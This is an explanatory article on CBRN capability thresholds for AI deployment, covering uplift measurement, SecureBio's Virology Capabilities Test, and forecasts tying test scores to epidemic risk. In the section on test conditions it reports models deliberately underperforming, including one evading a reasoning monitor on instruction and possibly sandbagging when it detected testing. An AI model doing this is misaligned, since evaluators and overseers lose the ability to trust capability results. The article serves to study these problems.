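# Capability tests as the basis for deployment thresholds on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk

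## What a CBRN capability threshold is

A chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI model. If a model reaches it, the developer must put specified safeguards in place or withhold the model. Safeguards limit misuse of a deployed model through measures such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, monitoring accounts and vetting users.

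Capability thresholds help a developer decide whether to release a trained model, to whom, and with which safeguards. If customers use the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can still tighten a filter or close an account after release. Developers lose that control when they release an open-weight model, because anyone may download and run its files, as Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the US research institute RAND, pointed out in a 2026 interview. Company policies typically split the release decision into two steps, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body to which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong. The developer first asks whether the model, without safeguards, has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If it does,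 the developer asks whether the planned safeguards reduce the danger enough for release. Capability tests can show that a model needs safeguards, but developers need other evidence to judge whether those safeguards are good enough.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed before the end of that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own policies and to state the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable. Four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, counted twelve published policies as of December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. Legal duties were introduced in 2025. Signatories to the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act undertake to define measurable tiers of risk, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires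 large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

### Compute, capability and risk

A developer could set the threshold at several points. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a May 2025 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, compares these options by how easy they are to measure and how closely they track harm.

A compute threshold limits the amount of computation used to train a model. Anyone with the training records can check it, even before the model exists. But it is only an indirect measure of potential harm, because two models trained with the same amount of computation may differ widely in what they know about biology.

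At the other end stands the risk threshold, a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm. This is what the public presumably cares about, and it is very hard to measure. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set out what the calculation would need. For any one route to an attack, the expected harm in a year is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm that a successful attempt does. The harm due to AI is the difference between the result with the model and the result without it, added up over all routes. The authors then multiply by a factor for the kind of release: 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers, less for one that only trusted users can reach, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. For cyberattacks they could complete the sum only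 by supplying many of the values themselves, as illustrations. For biological weapons they found the evidence too thin to support a numerical limit at all.

Capability thresholds lie between compute thresholds and risk thresholds. They describe what a model can do, or help someone do, but not how many people will try. The brief also lists outcome-based thresholds, which are based on how much the model would contribute to a given threat scenario; in practice these require much the same tests. The Frontier Model Forum prefers capability thresholds as a compromise because capability is easier to measure than risk and more closely related to harm than compute is. Its members are the companies that a stricter kind of limit would apply to, so its preference deserves some suspicion. But Anterola and colleagues, who would prefer a limit on expected harm, found that the same evidence was missing.

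A capability threshold is described in words, so a test score doesn't directly show whether a model has reached it. Some developers therefore set an indicator threshold, which is a score on a named test that they take as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. A model can reach that score without having the capability, or have the capability and score below it, so the choice of test and score matters a lot.

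### The formula that most companies share

According to the Forum's brief, the policies of all six member companies use slight variations on one core threshold for biology. A model meets this threshold if it is capable of "significantly enabling human individuals or groups with limited scientific expertise" in any attempt to "obtain, produce, or deploy biological threats, compared to other available resources". The policies that cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons mostly include them in the same sentence. Almost every word in that sentence needs a definition before anyone can test a model against it.

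| Words in the formula | What a tester must settle |
|---|---|
| "significantly" | How large a gain counts, and in what unit |
| "enabling" | Whether people must finish the task or only get further, and how reliably |
| "individuals or groups" | One person or a team, with how much time and money |
| "limited scientific expertise" | How much schooling, laboratory experience and skill with AI |
| "obtain, produce, or deploy" | Whether help with one stage is enough |
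| "biological threats" | Known or novel weapons, and what scale of harm |
| "other available resources" | Which tools, from which year, with or without other AI models |

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there is no agreed meaning for "significantly", or for "meaningful" and "material", which some companies use instead. Each developer has to judge for itself how much help is too much. Two companies could therefore run the same test, get the same result and reach opposite decisions, both within their policies.

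"Limited expertise" usually means a novice, a person with some basic scientific training but no expertise in the weapon domain. Each study sets its own limits, so a novice could be a biology undergraduate in one study and an engineer with no laboratory experience in another. The Forum reports full agreement only on the need to measure help to low-skilled people. Several companies also have thresholds for help to trained experts, where the concern is a new or more dangerous weapon.

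The last words of the formula set the baseline, which is the tools and information that the comparison group may use. This is usually the internet without an AI model. Some policies fix the baseline at a past year, which may become unrealistic as the world changes. Others compare a new model with whatever is available now. This allows what the Forum's *Risk Taxonomy* calls "risk creep", in which the total risk keeps growing even though no single model adds enough to the one before to cross the threshold.

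The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) illustrates the moving baseline. It compares how much Beam and a rival model, Kimi K3, help novices plan a biological weapon. With 20 participants and one marked outlier, it finds a slight safety advantage for Beam and concludes that neither model offers material help. But comparing two models cannot by itself show how much either adds to an internet search, which is what most readers would take the formula to mean.

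### Why every test is a proxy

Information is a small part of what an attacker needs. Guerra describes a long pathway in which someone must obtain materials, design, build and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, with technical and practical obstacles at every stage. They must also want to do it in the first place, and people with the skill rarely do. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article that collects the views of specialists, notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, while biological attacks remain extremely rare. The fear is that AI might give the skill to some of the people who do want to carry out an attack.

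A group can also succeed at one stage and fail at another. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a chemical weapon and killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway. An article in Transformer argues that the toll could have been far higher if the group had handled the release as well as the production. According to the article, most tests of AI in biology concern design and production in a laboratory, and researchers understand the operational side of an attack less well. A model that gave no help with laboratory work could still help with the operational side, and most current tests would miss it.

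Testers cannot run a test to the end of this chain. International treaties ban making biological and chemical weapons, national laws make it a crime, and a successful trial would endanger the participants and everyone nearby. A write-up of the trial might also serve as instructions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* therefore acknowledges that even the most realistic exercises rely on proxies, which are either harmless tasks that require similar skills or single parts of the pathway.

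How well a proxy predicts performance on the real task is therefore unknown, and nobody can check it directly. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a partial remedy. Researchers would score tasks for similarity and trust a proxy only after it had predicted performance on other tasks within a set distance, with an R² above 0.25 on new data. R² is the share of the variation in results that a prediction accounts for, so a proxy could pass while leaving nearly three quarters unexplained. The check would also be limited to tasks that are safe to run.

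A study can overestimate or underestimate the real risk. Participants start with a clear goal, a working laboratory and the materials, so they avoid obstacles that a real attacker would face, which makes the risk look higher than it is. But they may also give up sooner than a determined attacker would, and a small study may miss a real effect.

### Four kinds of test

Question sets, also called benchmarks, take the least time and labour to run. The tester gives the model a fixed list of questions or tasks and compares its score with the scores of other models or human experts. Software can do most of the marking, and a round of tests takes days. The results are easy to repeat and compare. However, they measure only the model's performance and don't show whether a person could use the answers.

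In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model as an attacker might, follow up on its replies and judge how much those replies would help an attacker. This reveals strengths and weaknesses that a fixed list of questions would miss. The verdict depends on who the specialists are. Unlike a novice, they also know which answers to distrust.

Planning studies involve the people the formula is about. The organisers typically assign participants at random to work with the model or with only the baseline tools, ask both groups for a written plan or answers to technical problems, and compare the marks. In a December 2024 taxonomy, the Frontier Model Forum groups planning studies with laboratory trials as "controlled studies", since both measure how much the model helps a person.

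Laboratory trials make the same comparison using safe materials. They are the most direct test of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. Only a trial of this kind is likely to show that a model can explain a technique but cannot get a beginner to perform it. These trials are small because they are slow and expensive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a study that lacked the statistical power to produce significant results, and recommends that future work focus more on how AI helps than on statistical significance.

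Developers tend to start with the cheaper tests. If a new model scores consistently below one that was safe to release, they may stop there. If it comes close to a threshold, they add tests involving experts and human participants. Laboratory trials are so expensive that the Frontier Model Forum suggests running them only from time to time, to gauge the general state of the risk, and applying the findings to comparable models. A release decision may therefore rest on the new model's question-set results and a laboratory result from an older model. In its biosafety brief, the Forum adds that a single test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that it is still unclear which combination of results would.

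All four kinds depend on elicitation, which is testers' effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or versions that do not refuse. A refusal lowers the score whether or not the model has the ability, so testers either use a version with its refusals reduced or apply a refusal adjustment, a correction for the questions that the model declined to answer. Elicitation methods keep improving after release, so a low score can go out of date even if the model does not change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites experiments in which models scored below their usual level after being told that high scores would restrict their deployment.

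### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's performance compared with the same or a similar person using other tools. If 20% of novices complete a task with the internet alone and 30% complete it with the model, the uplift is 10 percentage points as a difference, or 1.5 times as a ratio. Two studies can rank differently on these measures, because a small absolute gain produces a large ratio when hardly anyone succeeds without the model, and the ratio cannot be high when most people succeed without it.

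Researchers have not settled on one measure of uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates human studies since 2023. One, with 15 red-team cells, compares average scores and finds no significant difference (p = 0.64). Another reports a ratio: 57 novices working at computers were 4.16 times as accurate with AI. These two results can't be meaningfully compared, because the tasks, models and units all differ. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing uplift estimates across written tests and laboratory work for the same reason. It also points out that a state programme may gain little in relative terms because it starts from a high level, but that this small gain could matter more in absolute terms than a large gain for a beginner.

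Organizations use the word "uplift" to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that RAND has used it for any gain in human performance from AI, that the UK's AI Safety Institute has used it only for harmful tasks by bad actors, and that OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. A threshold based on uplift needs to specify which meaning applies, along with the unit and the baseline.

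### Why most of the evidence is about biology

Six of the twelve policies in METR's count cover all four CBRN domains; most of the rest name only biology, or biology and chemistry. The evidence is even narrower, since nearly all the human studies in the table just mentioned concern biology. Test labels can be broader than the tests themselves. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) puts Meta's tests of its programming model under the heading "chemical and biological", but they concentrate on biological agents.

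Biology is a good place to begin because much of the science is published in open journals, ordinary university laboratories have much of the equipment, and harmless organisms can stand in for dangerous ones. An infectious agent can also spread far beyond the people it first reaches, so the harm does not necessarily depend on how much of it an attacker makes.

Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons differ from biological ones in ways that affect both the risk and the testing. A chemical weapon does not spread from person to person, so its harm grows with how much someone produces and delivers, and governments control trade in many of the ingredients. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material, which an attacker would have to get from a licensed holder, and it would probably do more damage through contamination and panic than through deaths. For a nuclear weapon, the main barrier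 is fissile material, which a chatbot cannot supply. Governments also keep much of the design knowledge secret, so a researcher without clearance cannot write probing questions about it or tell whether a model's answers are right.

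## The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong or whose next step is unclear. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, published it in April 2025. It is the closest thing developers have to a common test of biological risk. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the developers that have cited SecureBio's tests in model reports or risk policies. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks dangerous capabilities, uses the Virology Capabilities Test because Anthropic had described it as shared across the major developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

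Before the Virology Capabilities Test, developers had other question sets, such as WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) and LAB-Bench (the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, from the research organisation FutureHouse), both from 2024. These use multiple-choice questions, so a model that knows nothing can still get a fair share right by guessing. LAB-Bench includes some troubleshooting, but it uses widely published procedures with glaring errors planted in them. WMDP is easy for current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 84.8% on 400 WMDP questions.

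### How SecureBio built it

SecureBio objected that exam-style tests reward a model for recalling facts, while much of the skill in a laboratory lies in working out why something failed. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how SecureBio tried to write questions that test this tacit knowledge. It recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and an average of just under six years. Sixty-eight of them wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and writers and reviewers didn't know each other's identities. Finally, SecureBio gave the questions to non-experts who could search the web, and removed the ones they could answer.

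More than a third of the original questions were dropped during development. Of the 322 that remain, 221 include an image and 101 are text only.

The questions cover virology methods that could be used in medicine or in an attack, along with some closely related methods. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small part of virology that it judged too hazardous to include in a test. The remaining techniques are all standard ones that researchers use daily for beneficial work. The test is therefore a proxy by design, and even a perfect score would not directly measure ability in the most dangerous work.

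### Why guessing doesn't help

Each question describes a laboratory situation and lists four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

With four statements there are 2⁴ = 16 possible selections, and with ten there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Random guessing would therefore be right about 6% of the time on the shortest questions and 0.1% on the longest, compared with 25% on a question with four options and one right answer.

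The format also gives low scores to people who know most of the answer. Suppose a question has six statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 80% of the time. If the judgements are independent, she gets the whole question right with probability 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 90% per statement, she would score 53%. Real statements within a question are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how someone who is right about most statements can score 22%, and how a modest improvement per statement can raise the overall score a lot.

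### The expert baseline

SecureBio recruited 36 virologists to take the test. Each named the methods they knew best and answered only questions on those. They averaged 22.1%.

This figure is strikingly low for people working in their own specialities. According to SecureBio, the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on after review, and a single expert is worse at finding this consensus than the team had expected. It suggests that models do better because their training data contain the views of many specialists. The all-or-nothing scoring must also account for some of the experts' low score.

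SecureBio ranks a model by comparing it with each virologist on the questions that virologist answered. With 36 virologists, each accounts for nearly three percentile points. A cut-off near the 80th percentile, such as the 31% that OpenAI uses, therefore depends on how seven or eight people happened to score on their own portion of the questions. That is a weak basis for a number that helps decide which safeguards a model needs, though the weakness no longer matters for current models, which score far above the cut-off.

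### Scores since 2024

The first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio published the test. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, outperforming 94% of the experts. A year later, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 outperformed all the experts, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. In June 2026, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* recorded another record score.

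| Model | Released or tested | Score | Share of experts outperformed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spring 2025 | 37.6% | 81% | SecureBio |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 48% | not given | TakeoverBench |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | all | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | all | SecureBio |
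| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57.8% | not given | OpenAI, from SecureBio's tests |

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, from May 2026, puts the latest models higher, at 55 to 61%, on a par with teams of top virologists. A month earlier, SecureBio had reported 52.0% as the highest score it had seen. The higher figures may come from newer models or from other testers using different settings. For example, SecureBio got the GPT-5.6 Sol score in the table without Codex, the OpenAI software that lets the model work as an agent.

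Progress on the test seems to have slowed. The best score in the table rose by about 10 points in the six months to April 2025 and by 14 points in the next seventeen months. It is hard to tell whether the models are improving more slowly or the test has less room left to measure improvement.

### What an outside tester gets

SecureBio also tests models for developers before release, under varying conditions. It had access to two unfinished versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous questions, but the model itself could still refuse. It answered everything on the virology test, but refused so often on a set of protein-design tasks that SecureBio could conclude little from them. Three SecureBio scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, also spent about 22 hours in open conversation with the model. They also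 found that refusals hid how much it knew about two of their specialities.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI added a "railfree" variant, which has neither the filters nor the trained habit of refusing. On one task, about the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders, the version meant for launch refused outright, while the railfree variant achieved the highest score SecureBio had recorded. The railfree result is the relevant one for a capability threshold, because anyone who steals the model or gets past its refusals has the ability that result measures.

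SecureBio chose its own methods for testing Sol, with suggestions from OpenAI on how to get the best performance. It had to trust OpenAI's statement that the version it tested was representative of the launch model, and it measured Sol's safeguards only after the limited release had begun. Sol refused 66% of the high-risk test prompts, compared with more than 90% for the best models, and answered 99% of the harmless ones. SecureBio had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get around GPT-5.5's refusals. It received four versions of GPT-6 Astra before release: a standard version, one without refusals and two with safeguards.

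SecureBio also licenses its tests to several developers and does paid projects for them. These financial ties are a reason to want government testers as well, although nothing suggests that they have softened SecureBio's findings, and the 66% figure is unflattering to OpenAI.

### The newer tests

Because models were overtaking virologists, SecureBio built more question sets and has kept them private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them, even by accident. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work on pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. Both are modelled on the virology test but have no images. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.7% on a second version of the virology test, almost exactly its score on the original.

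World Class Bio was meant to be the hard test, with 96 questions that require knowledge only a handful of specialists in the world have. A marker checks the model's free-form answers against a list of points each must contain and points it must not. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% in April 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% in June.

Even with these changes, human experts did not remain a useful benchmark for long. In April, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on all four tests, except for one specialist who had answered only two of the World Class Bio questions. SecureBio noted that earlier OpenAI models had done the same on the three newer tests.

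SecureBio has therefore moved towards tests in which the model completes a task instead of answering questions. In one of them, ReproBAIT, the model receives a scientific paper about a biological AI tool and has to rebuild the tool. The tools GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt achieved, on average, 82% of the originals' published performance. These tests are closer to real work, but they all take place on a computer.

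### How test conditions move a score

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 61.6% on World Class Bio, below the 67.6% of its predecessor, Sol. On 30 October, OpenAI corrected Astra's score to 59.2%. According to Infobae, an Argentine news site, Astra could search the web during the test, unlike the models it was compared with.

The correction is small, about two questions out of 96. It widened the gap between the two models from 6.0 to 8.4 points but changed no decision, since OpenAI already applied its safeguards for high biological risk to Astra. But if a threshold clause had set a cut-off of 60% on this test, Astra would have been above it in September and below it in November, with no change to the model.

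The lower score is also not obviously the right one. A tester must give two models the same tools to compare them fairly, but leaving search on makes more sense when estimating what a user could get out of Astra, because most users have it. A clause that specifies a test and a score therefore needs to specify the tools as well.

Refusals can change a score more than web search can. On the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI measured 55.8% for Astra, or 63.1% if every refused question counts as correct. SecureBio excludes refused questions, which would give about 60% on OpenAI's run, assuming that refusals first counted as wrong. OpenAI's adjustment gives an upper bound, which suits a cautious decision. SecureBio's method can mislead when a model refuses many questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and still outscored GPT-5.5 on the questions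 it answered, which may have been easier.

The margins of error that SecureBio publishes don't account for the choice of questions. GPT-5.5's score of 52.0% on the virology test has a published margin of 0.3 points, which can only reflect how much the score varies when the model repeats the same test. If SecureBio's virologists had written a different 322 questions of the same kind, the score could easily have been three points higher or lower. For the 96 questions of World Class Bio, the figure is about five points. This uncertainty matters less when two models answer the same questions than when a developer compares one model's score with a fixed threshold.

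Readers often can't check which conditions applied. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with STREAM, a checklist of what a report on such a test should contain. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro fully or partly met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any one test. Developers also differed in how they reported the Virology Capabilities Test.

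A model may also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on WMDP, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment shows that it can hide an ability, not that it does so unprompted. SecureBio found both gains and losses in the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on that model's system card, thezvi thinks the most likely explanation for the weak biology results is that the model detected that it was being tested and underperformed. OpenAI has not established this, but if it is possible, a fall in a score is weaker evidence of safety than a rise is of danger.

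### From a score to a danger

The argument for taking high scores seriously is that laboratory work often fails, and people without an experienced colleague get stuck. OpenAI's working hypothesis is that a lack of hands-on skill, including troubleshooting, is one of the main barriers to a novice making a known biological weapon. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that producing a virus is much harder than the basic recipe suggests. SecureBio's questions cover the points where virologists expect an unaided person to fail, so a model that answers them well could give the help an experienced colleague would.

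Whether it could do so for a novice is less clear, because in the test a virologist has already noticed what went wrong, decided which details are relevant, supplied a usable picture and listed the possible explanations. SecureBio accepts this objection "to some degree", but replies that tutorials, manuals and the same AI models can bring a beginner to the point where the expert question arises. That is plausible, but no question in the test starts early enough to check it. The test also covers only single exchanges, with no follow-up, as Bryce Cai of SecureBio points out in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on this work.

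Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who has interviewed veterans of Cold War weapons programmes, told the Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. A model that scores 58% makes at least one mistake on about four questions in ten. A virologist might catch the mistake, but a beginner would probably act on it and lose weeks. The article also cites a result showing that biology novices who took the test with AI help averaged 28%, about half of what the newest models scored alone.

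SecureBio says that models can now give the kind of troubleshooting advice that normally takes years of training, for harmless and harmful methods alike. It doesn't claim that the test measures danger itself. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test gives some support to the claim about harmful methods. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on it, against 52.0% on the virology test, so there is no sign that models are weaker on the more worrying material, although the pathogen test may be easier because it has no images. Cai adds that SecureBio has confirmed some model-written procedures in a real laboratory. Even so, working laboratories made little use of AI at the time. SecureBio asked some of the virology test's participants about a model that could match them on such problems, and almost all expected it to bring large gains in their work, but none said they were using one.

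Saturation is the more serious problem for anyone who wants to base a threshold on the test. A test is saturated when it can no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones, and Cai describes many biology tests as "pretty much saturated". A model's score was meaningful because it corresponded to a percentile among 36 virologists. Once a model outscores all of them, it has no higher percentile to reach, even if a score of 58% seems to leave plenty of room for improvement. If it then gained another ten points, nobody could say what the gain meant for an attacker.

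The upper end of the scale is also uncertain. SecureBio found a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and it has raised the problem of measuring progress once experts are no longer a reliable guide. If some answers in the key are wrong, a model would lose marks for answering those questions correctly, and the highest meaningful score would be below 100% by an unknown amount.

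Developers can still use the test to clear weak models for release. *Biorisk gym*, a proposal for a new kind of test, classes it with WMDP and LAB-Bench as a "rule-out" test, meaning that a model that fails is probably not dangerous, but a pass doesn't show how dangerous a model is. The leading developers could use this test that way only until early 2024, when their models started to pass it. For a small model, or an open-weight model from a developer further behind, a low score is still evidence that release is safe, and it takes little time or money to get.

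In response to the high scores, SecureBio wants legitimate researchers to keep access to expert-level help, with more oversight, and public models to withhold guidance on the methods most suited to causing mass harm. That is an argument for safeguards rather than for keeping a model off the market. How much a given score adds to the real risk is still "an open question", according to Mueller and Donoughe, though one forecasting study has tried to estimate it.

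## A forecasting study that ties a test score to epidemic risk

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which estimated the epidemic risk associated with a high score on the Virology Capabilities Test. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists who had done well in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths or more than $1 trillion in damage. Then they estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached a specified capability by early 2026.

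There were thirteen of these capability scenarios. In one, AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the test. In others, it enables a given share of non-experts to make a particular live virus. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, gives these medians for the experts:

| Assumption | Yearly risk, experts' median |
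|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make the virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' median for the virology test rose by 0.32 percentage points, from 0.38% to 0.7%, while the experts' rose by 1.2 points. The institute nevertheless describes the superforecasters' results as similar.

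The 0.4% belongs to the scenario about non-experts, so it is not the 1.5% reduced by safeguards, although people often quote the two together as if it were. It also assumes that developers keep their models' weights private and protect the models against attempts to get past refusals, and that the law makes DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. A developer can't meet all of these conditions alone. Even the 0.3% is not purely a risk of attack, because "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents.

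### When the capability arrived

Most of the experts expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent expected AI to match the top virology team after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio to compare models with teams of virologists, and found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched the top team. A government that had scheduled its safeguards by these forecasts would have been at least five years late.

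A later survey makes the 1.5% harder to interpret. In August 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit running a laboratory trial of AI help for novices, asked the institute for forecasts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the answers of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The survey also asked about the risk of such an epidemic in 2028, and the median was again 0.3%.

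By then o3 had met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. The new participants may not have heard about o3, or they may have expected safeguards to contain the danger or thought the test result mattered less than the earlier panel had supposed. A rule based on the 1.5% estimate would have been hard to defend a few months later.

### From a tolerable risk to a test score

Suppose, for illustration, that a government decides AI may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk of such an epidemic. If such an epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, this limit amounts to accepting at least 100 expected deaths a year.

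According to the experts' medians, AI that matches the top virology team raises the risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. That increase of 1.2 percentage points is twelve times the limit, so a developer would have to withhold such a model or find safeguards that remove at least 92% of the added risk. In the scenario about non-experts, safeguards reduced the added risk by 89%, from 0.95 to 0.1 points. The same percentage reduction here would leave 0.13 points, just over the limit. With the superforecasters' medians, it would leave 0.03 points, and the model would pass.

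The last step is to turn the capability into a score. Since o3 met the condition and scored 43.8% on the full test, the score corresponding to 1.2 points of added risk is probably no higher than about 44%. Leading models now score well above that. The cut-off for a limit of 0.1 points of added risk should be lower, but the institute's headline figures cover only one level of the test, so we can't tell from them how much lower.

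Forecasts at several levels of task difficulty would solve this. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), eleven cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to succeed in making and deploying malware with help from models that could solve increasingly hard test tasks. The researchers fitted a curve to the estimates, giving less weight to points where the experts disagreed. A policymaker can use such a curve to find the test score that corresponds to any level of risk they consider tolerable.

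Parry and colleagues have begun to link test results to epidemic risk in biology, using laboratory results instead of a written test. Their forecasters put the risk at 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeed at the trial's core tasks, 0.7% if 25% do, and 1.3% if half do. Between 5% and 25%, risk rises by about 0.02 percentage points for each extra point of success. If 5% of novices succeed without AI, a limit of 0.1 percentage points on added risk therefore sets the threshold at 10% succeeding with it. The same forecasters expected a success rate of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, so AI would cross this threshold in about 2029. This date assumes that they are better at predicting laboratory results than test scores.

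Each step depends on an assumption. The limit is a political choice, and existing law offers little help in setting it. California's Senate Bill 53 counts more than 50 deaths from one incident as a catastrophe, a far smaller event than the one in the forecasts. The government must also say whether its limit applies to one model or to all of them together. The forecasts describe a world in which AI has a capability, so if four companies have already released models at that level, withholding a fifth company's model removes little of the risk.

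Using the forecasts to choose a capability threshold assumes that the capability causes the extra risk. Setting that threshold as a test score also assumes that a given score will mean the same for later models tested under other conditions.

### How far to trust the forecasts

A conditional forecast can rise even if the condition itself doesn't cause the added risk. Someone who expected AI to match the top virologists after 2030, and is told to assume that it does so in early 2026, must also assume that AI is advancing much faster than they thought. They might raise their estimate of the risk because they now expect better design software or more automated laboratories by 2028. Holding back a model because of its virology score would not remove that part of the risk. The results give some reason to suspect that the experts reasoned this way, since several quite different capabilities raised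 their median forecast by a similar amount.

Individual forecasts also varied widely around the medians. In the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The experts' fivefold increase would add 0.02 percentage points to the lower estimate and 4 points to the higher one. A limit of 0.1 points on added risk would therefore allow the model's release under the lower estimate but not the higher.

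So the forecast depends heavily on who is on the panel. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament generally gave lower figures for catastrophic biological risk than specialists did. AI experts may be more worried still. The 272 surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from weapons and cyberattacks above 10% even with practical safeguards, although that category is much broader than biological risk.

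No event could settle who is right, either. Companies and police record cyberattacks, so analysts can correct a bad estimate of that risk. Anterola and colleagues point out that nobody can do the same for sophisticated biological attacks, because the modern record contains essentially no successful ones. Ten years without such an epidemic would barely favour one estimate over the other, since the chance of seeing none is 97% at a risk of 0.3% a year and 86% at 1.5% a year.

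Forecasts on nearer-term questions can be checked against results. Before Active Site's results came in, the median forecaster expected 12% of novices to complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst, but the groups were small enough that the difference could be chance. Together, the two surveys suggest that forecasters underestimated how soon models would do well on the written test and overestimated how much models would help a beginner in the lab. A threshold based on a test score depends on the link between written test performance and practical help.

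After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their opinions also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts too, and people can move toward a group's view without learning anything new about the risk.

The case for asking forecasters anyway is that somebody has to make this judgement. Even a perfect trial shows only what novices can do in a laboratory, and Parry and colleagues argue that what the result means for biosecurity depends on factors that no trial covers. Companies often stop at the trial. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that studies of human uplift are common in this field because reliable estimates of such rare and severe events are lacking. But a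 company that releases a model after a trial has still judged the remaining risk acceptable, and outsiders can't examine that judgement unless it is written down. This is a good reason to publish forecasts with their full spread, but a much weaker reason to put the median into law.

### Replacing one forecast with a chain

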